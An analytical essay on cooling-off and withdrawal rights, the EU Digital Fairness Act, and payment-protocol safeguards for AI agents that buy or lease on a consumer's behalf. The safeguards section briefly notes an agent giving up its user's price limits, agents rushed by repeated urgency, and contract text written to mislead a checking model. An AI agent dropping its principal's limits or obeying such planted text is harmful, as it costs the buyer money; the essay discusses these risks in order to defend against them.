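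Since June 19, 2026, traders who sell online in the EU have also had to provide a withdrawal function, usually a button. They must label it "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, and keep it easy to find for the whole withdrawal period. The consumer enters a name, identifies the contract and gives an address for the reply, then presses a second button to confirm. The trader must send an acknowledgement stating the date and time of the withdrawal.

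Both the American and European rules protect people who buy for private purposes. The bakery owner is leasing an oven for her business, so she would normally get neither the three-day nor the 14-day cooling-off period. France extends some of this protection to firms with five employees or fewer when the contract is outside their main activity, but only if the two sides met in person away from the seller's premises. Agents exchanging messages don't satisfy that condition, and an oven is arguably part of a bakery's main activity.

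Suppose the owner also wants an oven for her home kitchen, and her agent orders one online for $1,000 in a sale covered by EU rules. Because this is a private purchase, she can return the oven within 14 days of its arrival.

### How often buyers cancel

Buyers rarely use these rights. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the American law professor Jeff Sovern asked sellers how often their customers cancelled, and they generally said customers hardly ever did. In the paper's full title, Sovern describes the written notices as "illusory consumer protection".

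A low cancellation rate doesn't prove that a right is useless. Most buyers may simply be happy with what they bought, and sellers may behave better because they know that customers can cancel. The second explanation is hard to square with very low rates, though. Suppose a pushy sales pitch wins some extra customers, each worth $100 in profit, and a cancellation costs the seller $50. If a share *k* of these customers cancels, the pitch pays as long as

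100 × (1 − *k*) > 50 × *k*

so the seller has a reason to drop it only if more than two-thirds of them cancel. If 5% do, the seller still makes $92.50 on each extra customer.

People may also fail to cancel because they never read the notice, or because returning the product is a chore. A buyer who wants to return an oven after throwing away the box has to find new packaging and admit that she made a mistake. Sovern's evidence doesn't show whether people kept their purchases for these reasons or because they were satisfied. But it suggests that lawmakers shouldn't count on a withdrawal right to undo most rushed purchases, particularly if the buyer has to notice the problem without help.

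### Delay can make a low offer look better

Experiments with the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, have found that waiting can make people more willing to accept an offer. Cooling-off rules are based on the opposite assumption, that a buyer who waits will be harder to please.

In *Let Me Sleep on It* (2011), Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel made some responders wait about 10 minutes before answering. Those who waited accepted between 60% and 80% of low offers, compared with less than 20% among those who didn't. While waiting, people who feel insulted by a low offer seem to calm down and notice that a small sum is better than nothing.

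Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz tested a longer delay in a large internet experiment, *Cooling Off in Negotiations* (2015), which let responders reconsider after 24 hours. Some pairs divided a modest sum of cash, while others divided tickets for a lottery with several large prizes, to imitate high stakes. Responders rejected unfair offers less often when playing for lottery tickets than for cash. The wait reduced rejections further with lottery tickets but made little difference with cash. In an older experiment by Bosman, Sonnemans and Zeelenberg, an hour's wait had no effect either, so the large change Grimm and Mengel found may depend on details of their set-up.

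Accepting a low offer is usually more profitable than refusing it, since refusing earns nothing. But a proposer who expects the other side to accept can offer less. Suppose the leasing firm can propose a rent of $600 a month, which splits the $200 surplus evenly, or $690, which leaves the owner only $10. If she is certain to accept $600 but has only a 20% chance of accepting $690, the firm expects to gain $100 from the first offer and $38 from the second. If a compulsory wait raises her chance of accepting $690 to 70%, the firm expects to gain $133 from that offer and makes it, so a delay meant to protect her costs her money.

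This worry applies mainly to waiting periods, because the delay in these experiments came before the answer. The experiments also studied anger at an unfair split, while a buyer who signs in a hurry is more likely to be anxious about missing out or excited about a new oven. They don't test whether these feelings fade in time for her to cancel. Responders also had nothing to investigate, whereas a real buyer can use the extra day to get a second quote, which would probably help her more than calming down.

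### Who should pay when a buyer changes her mind

Omri Ben-Shahar and Eric Posner, in *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (2011), treat the right to cancel a purchase as a trade-off. It lets buyers learn what a product is worth to them by trying it, but the product loses value while they do, and someone has to bear that loss if they cancel.

Who bears that loss affects whether the owner returns the home oven. Suppose it costs $1,000 new, the shop can resell it for $700 after a week's use, and the owner discovers that it is worth only $800 to her. With a full refund, she returns it and is $200 better off than if she kept it, but the shop loses $300, so together they are $100 worse off. If she had to pay for the $300 of lost value, she would get back only $700 and would keep the oven. If the oven were worth only $600 to her, she would return it despite that charge, which makes sense because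 somebody else would pay $700 for it.

Charging for use therefore leads buyers to return the right things. It also keeps other customers from paying for those returns. If one oven in 10 comes back and the shop bears the $300 loss each time, it has to charge about $33 more for each of the nine that people keep.

Charging for use could deter buyers from cancelling a purchase they were pressured into by a salesperson or a countdown, because they may fear a deduction from their refund. A seller could also exaggerate the damage. EU law compromises by letting the buyer unpack and inspect goods roughly as she could in a shop, and charging her only for value lost through further use. She normally pays the return postage too. So the owner could take the oven out of its box and try the door without a deduction, but would owe the shop something if she baked in it for a week. She would owe nothing for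 use if the shop had never told her about her right to withdraw.

Ben-Shahar and Posner also observe that American sellers often let customers return goods even though the law rarely requires it. Competition can evidently lead sellers to offer this right when buyers look for it, but that is less likely with a term that nobody reads, such as the termination clause on page 9 of a lease.

### Telling the agent or telling the buyer

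The withdrawal period depends on what the seller tells the buyer, but that information may reach only the buyer's agent. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026), written for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe, examines this problem. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the think tank's members that gave support or comments, although the views are Busch's own.

Busch argues that EU consumer law assumes a human is clicking through a screen. Some agents press the same buttons a person would. Others exchange structured messages with a shop's computer through an API, a channel that lets programs communicate directly. These agents never encounter a withdrawal button or a notice in large print, so a shop can't comply with the law by displaying one.

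Under the Consumer Rights Directive, an online buyer must also explicitly acknowledge that an order obliges her to pay, usually by pressing a button with words to that effect. If the shop doesn't arrange this properly, the contract doesn't bind the buyer. Busch finds it unclear whether an agent can give that acknowledgement or whether the buyer has to confirm separately. If only a person can give it, the buyer could refuse to honour an order that her agent placed alone. Shops would then have a strong reason to turn her agent away.

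The length of the withdrawal period raises the same question. Suppose the shop sends its notice of the 14-day right to the agent, which files it without telling her. If telling the agent counts as telling her, she has 14 days from delivery. If it doesn't, she could have 12 months more, and could return a well-used oven without paying for the wear. The shop needs to know which applies to price the oven sensibly.

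With goods, she at least learns of the purchase when it is delivered. Services are riskier because their cooling-off period runs from the day of the contract. If her agent takes out a maintenance plan for the oven on March 1 and she first notices it on her card statement on March 20, an ordinary 14-day period is already over. She could lose the right to withdraw even sooner, before she knows about the contract, if her agent told the company to start work at once, because consumers generally lose that right once the company has finished the service with their consent.

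Busch notes that EU consumer law gives little guidance on who bears the loss if a fault causes an agent to buy the wrong product or exceed a spending limit. A withdrawal right simplifies this dispute for ordinary goods such as an oven, because the buyer can return them without proving who was responsible. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms or plane tickets.

### A contract nobody has seen

In the United States, the owner would probably lose if she argued that there is no contract because no human agreed to it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, allows two parties' electronic agents to form a contract even if nobody reviewed the terms or knew about them. It applies to businesses as well as consumers, so it is also relevant to the bakery's lease.

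English law reaches a similar result differently. A program can't be a legal agent because it isn't a legal person, but courts can treat its output as the act of whoever used it. The Law Commission of England and Wales concluded in *Smart Legal Contracts* (2021) that existing law could handle contracts that software carries out, and sometimes makes, without a new statute. On October 30, 2026, the UK regulators for competition, financial conduct, data protection and communications published a joint statement on how current law applies to personal AI agents, announced in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026). Online buyers in the UK have a 14-day right to cancel much like the EU's.

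A very bad price might not get someone out of a contract either. In a case that reached Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led programs to trade at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2, the firm that had profited, sued. The court held that the trades stood. No human knew about the mistake when the programs made the contracts, so the judges looked at what B2C2's programmer knew and intended when writing the code, and found no intention to exploit an error. English courts don't have to follow the decision, and one judge dissented. Still, a business like the bakery has no consumer rights, so it should assume that a lease signed by its agent is binding.

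### When cancelling costs nothing

Sellers can afford cooling-off rights partly because so few people use them. An agent could fill in the cancellation forms that people find a chore, and could cancel purchases for thousands of customers in a morning, so these rights could become more expensive for sellers.

This could solve the problem that Sovern found. The owner's agent could check each purchase again a few days later, compare its price with what others are paying, and ask her whether to return it. She would not have to remember the deadline or look for the button. The right would then protect even people who would not act on their own, provided that they have an agent that makes these checks.

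But agents could also use the right to cancel to compare products at home. Suppose an agent orders five ovens from five shops, lets its owner look at them in her kitchen and sends four back. If each return costs a shop $50 to handle, the five shops together have to recover $200 from one sale. When only one oven in 10 is returned, handling adds less than $6 to the price of each oven sold.

An agent could also cancel whenever the price falls. If the oven drops to $950 ten days after she bought it, the agent can withdraw and order it again. A shop that sells 100 of these ovens a week would have about 200 recent buyers who could each save $50 this way, so a price cut could cost it $10,000 before any extra sales. It might therefore cut prices less often. The cost of return postage limits both tactics for a heavy oven, but may limit them very little for small items or a subscription that ends with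 a message.

Busch suggests giving agents their own means of cancelling, a "withdrawal API" alongside the button. Without one, a consumer whose agent buys through an API might have to search for a web page she has never visited. Ideally, Busch argues, the technical standards that agents and shops use to exchange orders would require notices, consent and a way to cancel, so that no shop could leave them out. Busch would wait to write such rules until it is clearer which standards will prevail. The case for a withdrawal API is good, but an API would also make mass cancellation easier, which would make Ben-Shahar and Posner's question about who pays more urgent.

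### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that explicitly addresses AI agents. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. A companion proposal would amend the Consumer Rights Directive, which contains the 14-day right of withdrawal.

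Article 26 of the main proposal covers companies that provide consumers with software able to conclude contracts for them. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an article by lawyers at the firm William Fry, this includes both a shop's own assistant and an independent agent that buys from many shops. On first use, the consumer would have to choose one of three settings:

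- The agent asks her to confirm every contract.
- It asks only about contracts that meet criteria she sets, such as a price above her limit.
- It never asks.

She could change her mind at any time. Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, adds that she could limit how long her choice lasts, and that the provider would have to send her a lasting record of it. When the agent does ask, it must first show her the main facts, including the price and who the trader is.

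If the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has some other conflict of interest, the agent must disclose this and get her confirmation, even if she told it never to ask. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore act alone, but one funded by commissions would have to stop each time it proposed a contract that it was paid for. This rule addresses the fourth source of pressure in the oven lease, a platform that earns a fee when the owner signs.

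These rules let her control whether she sees a deal, but they don't guarantee her time to judge it. A screen showing the price and the trader's name could meet the information requirement and still leave her 10 minutes to read 4,800 words. The extra confirmations also depend on her paying attention. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew, so if a commission-funded agent asks constantly, she might soon start approving its requests automatically.

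Article 27 relaxes some of the duties to provide information when both sides use automated systems. Busch's July paper suggests instead that sellers might give agents more information, in a form the agents can filter, because agents don't suffer from information overload. Cutting a notice that no human would see may be harmless, but if the owner's agent later has to explain a contract to her, it can only pass on what the seller disclosed.

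### False urgency

In the EU, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 already bans sellers from seeking an immediate decision from consumers by falsely claiming that a product, or particular terms, will be available only for a very limited time. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new regulation would replace that directive but keep its substance.

The EU proposal would also add 10 deceptive designs to the list of practices that are always illegal, bringing the total to 62. They include creating the impression that goods are scarce and making the highlighted choice look like the only one, according to Dolejš. The ban would cover false claims that products are almost sold out (Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026)). The list also includes fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people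 reverse a decision. A platform that told a private customer "only one oven left" when it had 40, or kept asking after she had said no, would break the law.

A more general article would forbid traders from running online interfaces in ways likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that the EU already has a similar rule for online platforms, but that this one would cover every trader with an online interface. The Commission could add new designs to the blacklist without waiting for Parliament to pass another law. In some cross-border cases, it could also fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

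None of this clearly stops a seller from making an offer that really does expire after 10 minutes. The seller hasn't lied about the deadline, even if it chose one that short to keep buyers from comparing offers. Regulators could try to treat a very short deadline as manipulation, but they would have to argue that it is.

It is also uncertain how far these rules protect an agent. If a shop's agent sends a false deadline to the owner's agent, she may never see it on any interface. The old ban on false time limits might still apply, because the deadline is meant to get her money, but Busch counts the lack of any rule protecting agents themselves from manipulation among the most urgent gaps in existing law. Busch expects agents to resist some tricks that work on people, perhaps including countdown timers, but rightly calls this plausible but unproven. In Sehgal and colleagues' job negotiations,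 repeating a line that urged agents to hurry made them settle much more often.

### Withdrawal under the proposals

According to the proposal's recitals (the explanatory notes before its articles), a consumer doesn't give up her right of withdrawal by using an agent, even one that never asks for confirmation. The owner would therefore keep her 14 days to withdraw from the home oven purchase, and she could cite the recitals if the shop claimed that her agent had waived that right. The recitals don't by themselves settle whether notice to the agent counts as notice to her.

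The companion directive, by contrast, is a simplification measure. The Commission describes its changes to the Consumer Rights Directive as targeted amendments that reduce traders' paperwork while maintaining consumer protection. The package is therefore not a large extension of withdrawal rights to deals made by agents.

The draft's rule on free trials may be the most promising one for people who forget to cancel. The company would have to remind the customer when the trial ends, and a paid subscription would begin only if she expressly agreed. In *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of experts' reactions, Christoph Busch praised the rule but criticised a loophole: it covers only free trials, so a company could avoid it by charging a symbolic €1.

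Article 26 does not cover financial services, and the whole proposal concerns sales to consumers. It would not cover the bakery's lease even if the leasing firm were based in Brussels.

### Supporters and critics

Busch is the most prominent supporter of the rules on agents, and calls the proposal the biggest reform of EU consumer law in 20 years. In *Digitalregeln*, Busch describes the agent rules as especially important because they should keep consumers in control of automated purchases. Busch isn't a neutral judge, having argued for such rules before the proposal appeared. Dolejš reports that the Commission's impact assessment also cites Busch's work.

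The July paper had argued for acting now. The EU dealt with online platforms only once they were entrenched, and Busch thinks that this time waiting is more dangerous than writing early rules for products that may then develop differently. If the law stays unclear, cautious companies may keep their agents out of Europe, while less cautious ones offer agents that leave people less protected than if they had bought the same thing themselves.

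Busch also suggested lighter rules where a person confirms each purchase and stricter ones where nobody does, because a person who confirms has a last chance to catch a mistake. Some purchases, such as those above a certain value, might need fresh human confirmation in any case. This is sensible if the person has time to review the purchase, but her confirmation is a weak reason for lighter rules if she has only three minutes and is busy with something else.

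In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the ban on 10 deceptive designs but objects that the proposal often leaves people to protect themselves. The main example is that companies could keep addictive features such as endless scrolling on by default as long as they provided an off switch. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where confusing choices wore people out and then became an argument for weakening privacy law.

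That article leaves the agent rules for separate analysis, but the objection applies to them too. Someone setting up a shopping agent for the first time wants to buy something and may pick whichever setting gets her past the screen. That choice could govern her purchases for years. Domínguez de Olazábal also argues that anyone can be vulnerable when exhausted or short of money. The draft widens its definition of vulnerability to include serious circumstances that impair a person's judgement, but being busy would probably not qualify.

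Four legal scholars were more reserved on the day of publication. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) saw significant advances in the proposal but questioned its scope and coherence. They left open whether it would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

Before they saw this draft, Apple, Google, TikTok and other technology companies opposed a new law in the public consultation, arguing that existing EU rules already covered the harms, according to the EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. They have a point about invented deadlines, since the 2005 ban is clear enough. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often covers deceptive designs, but replies that they spread anyway because regulators had to prove unfairness case by case. The companies' argument is weaker for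 agents, because the present rules don't settle who has to press the button.

The timing could cause trouble for both businesses and buyers. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers 12 months short for a law that would require changes to consumer websites and apps across the EU. Buyers may find it long, because agents that pay by card are already on sale in the United States and, under the published timetable, the act may not be fully in force until 2030.

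American lawmakers have started with sellers that shut agents out. DWT (2026) reports that the proposed AI AGENT Act would make large platforms admit a consumer's authorised agent "on the same terms as a user". In 2026, a federal appeals court lifted an order against the AI company Perplexity's shopping agent in a dispute with Amazon. The court held that, under a computer-crime law, the person accessing Amazon's systems was the user who directed the agent. Equal access would let an agent reach any cancellation page a human customer can use. But American federal law gives customers no general right to cancel most online purchases, so the agent could only use the returns policy the seller chose to offer.

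## What can be built into agents and offers?

Consumer law barely covers the lease, so the bakery's owner has to rely on how her agent works and what the leasing firm will agree to. She can set up some safeguards herself, such as spending limits or a second program that checks contracts. Others, such as offers that stay open longer or a delay before the lease takes effect, need the firm's cooperation, and the firm may want something in return.

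### Limits on price and terms

A mandate avoids the 10-minute countdown, but it covers only what the owner thought of in advance. If she authorises any three-year lease below $650 a month, the firm can ask for $600 and add a $3,000 delivery charge. A cap of $23,400 on the total cost over 36 months would block that offer, but not the $2,500 termination fee. If she ended a $620 lease after a year, she would pay $9,940 ($7,440 in rent plus the fee), which is well under the cap.

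She therefore needs a separate limit on the cost of leaving, and a rule for clauses she hasn't thought of. The agent could be set to sign only if every clause is of a type she has already approved, and to send anything unusual back to her. But she would then have to decide on each unusual clause under a deadline, and a firm that wants to rush her can add one on purpose.

The limits also have to be kept outside the language model, which might otherwise give them up, as the buyer's agent did in the iPhone test. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for this purpose in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in.

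### Signed mandates in AP2

In AP2, a "mandate" is any signed record of what a user approved, either before or at the time of purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop verifies it. A payment mandate covers the payment, and the companies that handle the card verify it.

When the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the shop signs it. A screen that runs on ordinary code, not a language model, shows the user the contents and the payment. She approves, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs both mandates. The mandates contain a code computed from the cart, so any change to the cart would change the code. The shop checks the code against its latest version of the cart, so nobody can swap the contents after she has approved them.

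A user who will be absent signs limits in advance instead of approving a specific cart. The signed limits name her agent's digital key, so no other program can use them. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs the specific purchase with that key and presents both documents. The shop and the card companies check that the purchase fits the limits. The agent must not use the same authority for a second purchase unless it has received a rejection for the first. For ordinary purchases, this rule would guard against the bakery agent's mistake of signing five leases.

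AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the standard limits on payments, which include a range for the amount, a total budget, approved payees, and the earliest and latest payment dates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists only two standard limits on the purchase itself: which merchants the agent may use and which items it may buy. In one example, the signed cart for a $199 pair of shoes records a 30-day return policy, but no standard limit lets the user require one, cap a termination fee, or require an offer to stay open for a day. The design does allow developers to add such limits.

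The amount limit goes to the card companies rather than the shop, which helps hide a buyer's highest price. A shop that processes its own payments would see the limit, but only after agreeing on a price. It could still use that number in the next negotiation.

AP2 recommends that a mandate expire as soon as the task allows. The one in the shoe example lasts an hour. An early expiry limits the damage a faulty agent can do, but it can also pressure the user's own side, since an agent with an hour left has less time to collect competing quotes. The bakery owner would do better with a mandate that lasts a week and permits only one lease.

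AP2's *Flow Examples* explains that a shop can also send an absent user's purchase back to her for approval. This is useful if the shop isn't sure what she wants. But a shop could combine the request with a short expiry and rush someone who had set her limits calmly in advance. Her signature wouldn't show how long she had spent reading the terms.

### What the card networks require

*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a framework for agent payments on April 18, 2026. Visa's rulebook now requires agent purchases to use identity checks that follow Visa's specifications and a token in place of the card number, according to *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons. Developers must register their agents so that Visa can verify each agent's signature before releasing payment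 details, and the system works from purchase instructions the consumer has approved. In July, Visa (2026) announced that agents were making real purchases from independent shops in Europe within limits that cardholders set.

Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons. The company has instead published a draft standard with Google, *Verifiable Intent* (2026). Under the standard, a purchase approval lasts about 15 minutes if the user is present, while an agent's authority to act for an absent user lasts between 24 hours and 30 days. Software can enforce limits on the amount, the payee and the merchant. Descriptions such as brand, colour and size are only for information, so an agent that buys the wrong size may pass every automatic check. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that the standard fits well with AP2 but doesn't depend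 on it.

Fourez (2026) writes in the company's announcement, *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, that the draft is also meant to help merchants judge whether to ask for further confirmation. A merchant that fears refunds has a reason to ask, but one that profits from hasty purchases has a reason not to, so a buyer shouldn't rely on the seller to slow the purchase down.

American Express plans to pay for some mistakes made by AI agents. Under the terms in *The next generation of commerce*, US cardholders could claim if their registered agent departed from instructions they had confirmed and they had first tried to return the purchase. A claim may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as "best" or "really nice". Precise limits would therefore both restrain an owner's agent and help her prove that it disobeyed. The protection would not help if she approved a bad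 deal in a hurry, because the agent would have followed her instructions.

Other remedies are uncertain. FBT Gibbons argues that American rules on unauthorised electronic transfers may not apply when a consumer gave the agent access and it bought the wrong thing. Visa's rules hold cardholders responsible for what their agents do, according to *Who Pays to Unwind It*, a newsletter from the vendor TinyFish. Some agents can pay through x402, a digital currency system that settles payments immediately and has no procedure for reversing them. Buyers who use it have a greater need for safeguards that work before payment.

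These rules mostly concern proof of what the buyer authorised. They would be more useful to the bakery owner if they also gave her a minimum time to decide, but neither AP2's standard limits nor the limits that Mastercard says software can enforce include one.

### A minimum life for offers

The owner's agent could refuse to settle on terms unless they stay open for at least a set time. If she checks her phone every four hours and needs two hours to read the lease and call her accountant, an offer has to last at least six hours. A full day would also allow for an offer that arrives in the evening.

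Keeping the offer open for a day costs the firm something, but less than the week in the earlier example, when the monthly rent could move by $30. Random movements grow roughly with the square root of time, so the typical change in a day is 30/√7, or about $11 a month. An owner who watched the market and used the old price only if rents had risen would cost the firm half of that a month on average, or about $204 over the lease. An owner who uses the day only to read the contract costs it nothing on average. A firm might therefore charge a little for the extra day, but it has no good reason to rule one out entirely unless another customer is waiting.

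A firm could evade the rule by quoting two prices, such as $620 if she signs within 10 minutes and $660 for the next 24 hours. Her agent should then treat $660 as the real offer when comparing quotes. The firm could also reserve the right to withdraw the offer at any time, so the agent needs a written promise that it won't.

Experimental evidence supports this safeguard, but it comes from people rather than AI agents. In Niederle and Roth's laboratory job market, participants waited for better information when the rules allowed only open offers. Participants didn't have to read long contracts, so the experiment is better evidence for the benefit of comparing offers than of reading them.

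### Collecting offers before accepting one

The agent can also announce that it will collect quotes until a set time and accept none before then. Like a batch auction on an exchange, this removes the reward for being slightly faster. It would also stop an agent from taking the first proposal it receives, a tendency Bansal and colleagues found in every model they tested.

The right length depends on how quickly quotes arrive. If each one is equally likely to be worth anything from $0 to $100 a month to the owner, the best of *n* quotes is worth 100*n*/(*n* + 1) on average. One more quote then adds

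100 / ((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2))

a month. Suppose one quote arrives each day and the failing oven costs her $60 a day. A seventh quote adds about $64 over the lease, just enough to justify the wait, while an eighth adds $50 and isn't worth it. If agents reply within minutes, she can collect the same seven quotes in 10 minutes at a cost of about 42 cents.

Collecting quotes during a set window only works if the quotes stay valid until the window closes. A firm that wants to avoid comparison can set its offer to expire a minute earlier, so the agent should tell every firm when the window closes and ask for offers that last at least a day beyond it. The agent should also keep the quotes private, or firms will wait until the last second to see what they have to beat.

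For agents of this kind, collecting offers is still only a proposal.

### When the owner doesn't answer

Suppose the owner has her phone switched off when the 10 minutes run out. The agent could be set to sign the lease or to let it lapse, and letting it lapse isn't obviously the better choice. With the earlier figures, signing unread costs her $200 on average (a 5% chance of a $4,000 clause), while letting it lapse costs her $270 (a 30% chance of losing $900).

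The argument for letting the offer lapse is that the share of leases containing the clause wouldn't stay at 5%. A firm that knew her silence meant yes could send its worst contracts at three in the morning. Once more than about 7% of leases contained the clause, signing by default would cost more than letting offers lapse. If the default is no deal, the firm has to get her attention to make a sale.

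AP2 works this way for purchases, because each one needs a signature from the user or from an agent with authority to buy. A seller can still get around this by first asking for a smaller commitment, such as a cheap trial month that becomes a 36-month lease unless the owner cancels. Her agent should treat the trial as a 36-month commitment from the start.

### A hold before large commitments

With a contractual hold, the agent can accept within the 10 minutes, but the lease takes effect two days later and only if the owner confirms it. This gives her time to read it before she is bound. The hold works like a statutory waiting period, except that the parties agree to it by contract.

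The two-day hold costs her $120 if her old oven is spoiling $60 worth of bread a day. It costs the firm about $41 in rent on the idle oven, at $620 a month. She could offer to pay that $41 if she decides against the lease. A firm with a serious chance of losing another customer might reasonably want more.

If the hold applies only to commitments above $10,000, a firm could avoid it by splitting the lease into three one-year contracts of $7,440. The agent should therefore add up all its commitments to the same counterpart. AP2's budget limit does this for repeated payments under one mandate. AP2 also lets a user set an earliest payment date, which could delay payment for two days, but the contract might already bind her during the delay. Under Mastercard's draft, her approval would lapse after about 15 minutes, so a purchase with a two-day hold would need a second approval.

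A right to back out worked well in the laboratory job market, but applicants lost only one point by using it. A large cancellation fee could discourage an owner from using the hold even when the lease is bad.

### Review that depends on the stakes

An owner who has to approve every bag of flour will probably pay less attention when the lease arrives. Matching review to the stakes saves her attention for the contracts that can hurt her. Using the earlier figures of a 5% chance of a bad clause, a 60% catch rate and $20 of reading time, she should read a contract whenever such a clause could cost her more than about $667, provided the offer won't lapse while she reads.

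That threshold applies to what she could lose rather than to the price. A $620 lease that she can cancel in any month may need less attention than a $30 monthly subscription with a three-year minimum term, which commits her to $1,080. A firm could exploit a threshold based on price by asking for a low rent and high fees.

Small purchases still need some checking, or suppliers will learn that nobody looks. Suppose the agent makes 200 small purchases a year, a tenth of them are overpriced, and the owner would recognise 60% of those as overpriced. If she checks 10 purchases at random, she has a 46% chance of finding at least one bad price, and if she checks 20, the chance is 71%. Finding one would give her a reason to look at the rest of that supplier's bills.

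Keil's account of purchasing teams suggests that companies already find such thresholds convenient, but not that they set them at the right level.

### A second automated check

A separate program can compare 4,800 words with the owner's instructions within seconds. If it marks three clauses totaling 300 words, she can read them in a little over a minute, which fits into a 10-minute window, though she still won't know what the program missed.

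The checker can be a program with fixed rules or a second language model. Fixed rules can block any rent above $650 however persuasive the firm's agent is, but a rule that looks for "termination fee" would miss an "equipment recovery contribution". A second language model is more likely to recognise the disguised fee, but the contract could contain text written to mislead it. AP2's designers expect such attacks on the shopping agent. To contain the damage, they rely on limits that ordinary code can check. Ideally, the owner would have both.

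A second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the agent and the checker each miss 30% of bad clauses. If their mistakes are unrelated, 9% get past both. But if the checker misses 80% of the clauses that the agent missed, as it might if both run on the same model, 24% get past both. The checker will also raise false alarms, and if the offer expires soon, the owner may not have time to find out that an alarm was false.

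Anthropic already uses an automated check in place of most approval requests for its coding agent. No comparable evidence supports using such a check on leases, where a clause can be legitimate but bad for one particular customer.

### The safeguards applied to the oven lease

The table assumes that the original offer lasts 10 minutes, the minimum life of an offer is one day, a hold lasts two days, and the owner needs at least 20 minutes to read the lease.

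| Safeguard | Time gained for review | Deals at risk | What stays unprotected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate with limits | No review needed at the end | Good leases just outside the limits | Clauses she didn't foresee | In use for purchases |
| Minimum offer life | Almost a day | Last ovens, changing loan rates | A bad price with no rival quote | Tested with people |
| Collection window | None unless quotes outlast it | Quotes that expire early | Bad clauses in the best quote | Proposed |
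| No answer means no deal | None | Any lease she misses | A hurried yes | Built into AP2 |
| Two-day hold | Two days | Firms with other customers waiting | Bad clauses, if she doesn't read | Similar rule tested with people |
| Review scaled to stakes | None, but more attention | Few | Many small losses | In use, vendor's account |
| Second automated check | Cuts reading to a few minutes | Leases with false alarms | Clauses both programs miss | In use for coding |

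Only the minimum life and the hold directly give the owner more time to approve an offer, and they also depend most on the firm. A firm that makes all its customers decide in 10 minutes is unlikely to change its practice for one bakery.

### Refusing rushed offers together

The firm could stop rushing customers if enough of them refused. In the earlier example with one rival quote, it could charge about $650 a month with an expiry and $600 without one. Its other customer pays $500, so the firm gains $150 a month more from a rushed lease and $100 more from an open one. If a share *s* of customers refuse rushed offers, the firm's average gain from rushing everyone is 150 × (1 − *s*), which is less than $100 when *s* is more than a third.

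An owner who refuses alone doesn't move the firm towards open offers. If the rival quote doesn't arrive, she has given up a lease worth $50 a month to her, or $1,800 in total. But once more than a third of customers refuse, the firm does better with open offers at $600. All its customers then save $1,800, including those who would have accepted in a hurry.

That makes refusal hard to organise one customer at a time, since each bakery would prefer the others to take the risk. A company that supplies agents to 40% of the firm's customers could pass the threshold by making refusal the default setting, but it would also be using considerable market power. FBT Gibbons ask whether the companies that control payment systems for agents might raise competition problems, and a supplier that told thousands of competing bakeries' agents which offers to reject could face the same question.

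The calculation assumes that the firm treats everyone alike. If it could see which agents refuse rushed offers, it would make open offers to them and keep rushing the rest. The rule would then protect even a single bakery, as Schelling's argument would predict. But the firm would have to believe that the agent follows the rule, and any agent can claim to. A minimum offer life written into a signed mandate would be more convincing, if the agent showed it before the firm chose its deadline. AP2's agents normally present their mandates at checkout, which is too late.

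Nobody has shown that AI agents can change sellers' behaviour this way. The closest real cases are mixed. American graduate schools share a rule against binding early acceptances, but federal judges keep returning to early hiring.

### Deals with real deadlines

A blanket refusal also rejects offers that have short deadlines for good reasons. Suppose one rushed offer in 10 comes from a firm that really can't wait, and losing it costs the owner $900. The rule then costs her $90 per lease on average. That is small compared with $1,800 if enough others follow the rule, but it is simply a loss if they don't. Her own deadline can make the cost far greater. If the school contract starts tomorrow, a rule that demands 24 hours could lose her the contract as well as the oven. Her agent should shorten the minimum time it demands as that date approaches, without telling the firm why.

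The agent could also ask why an offer expires so soon and accept if the reason is good, but firms would soon learn which reasons work. An exception that is harder to exploit would let the agent accept a rushed offer within its mandate if the owner can cancel within two days and pay the firm for the time the oven sat idle. A firm that set a short expiry to prevent comparison would then gain little from it. A firm with only one oven left might still agree to these terms for a $41 fee, or for a larger one if its other customer won't wait. If the firm refuses any fee the owner could sensibly pay, she has to either rely on the mandate she gave the agent, with no right to cancel, or lose the oven.
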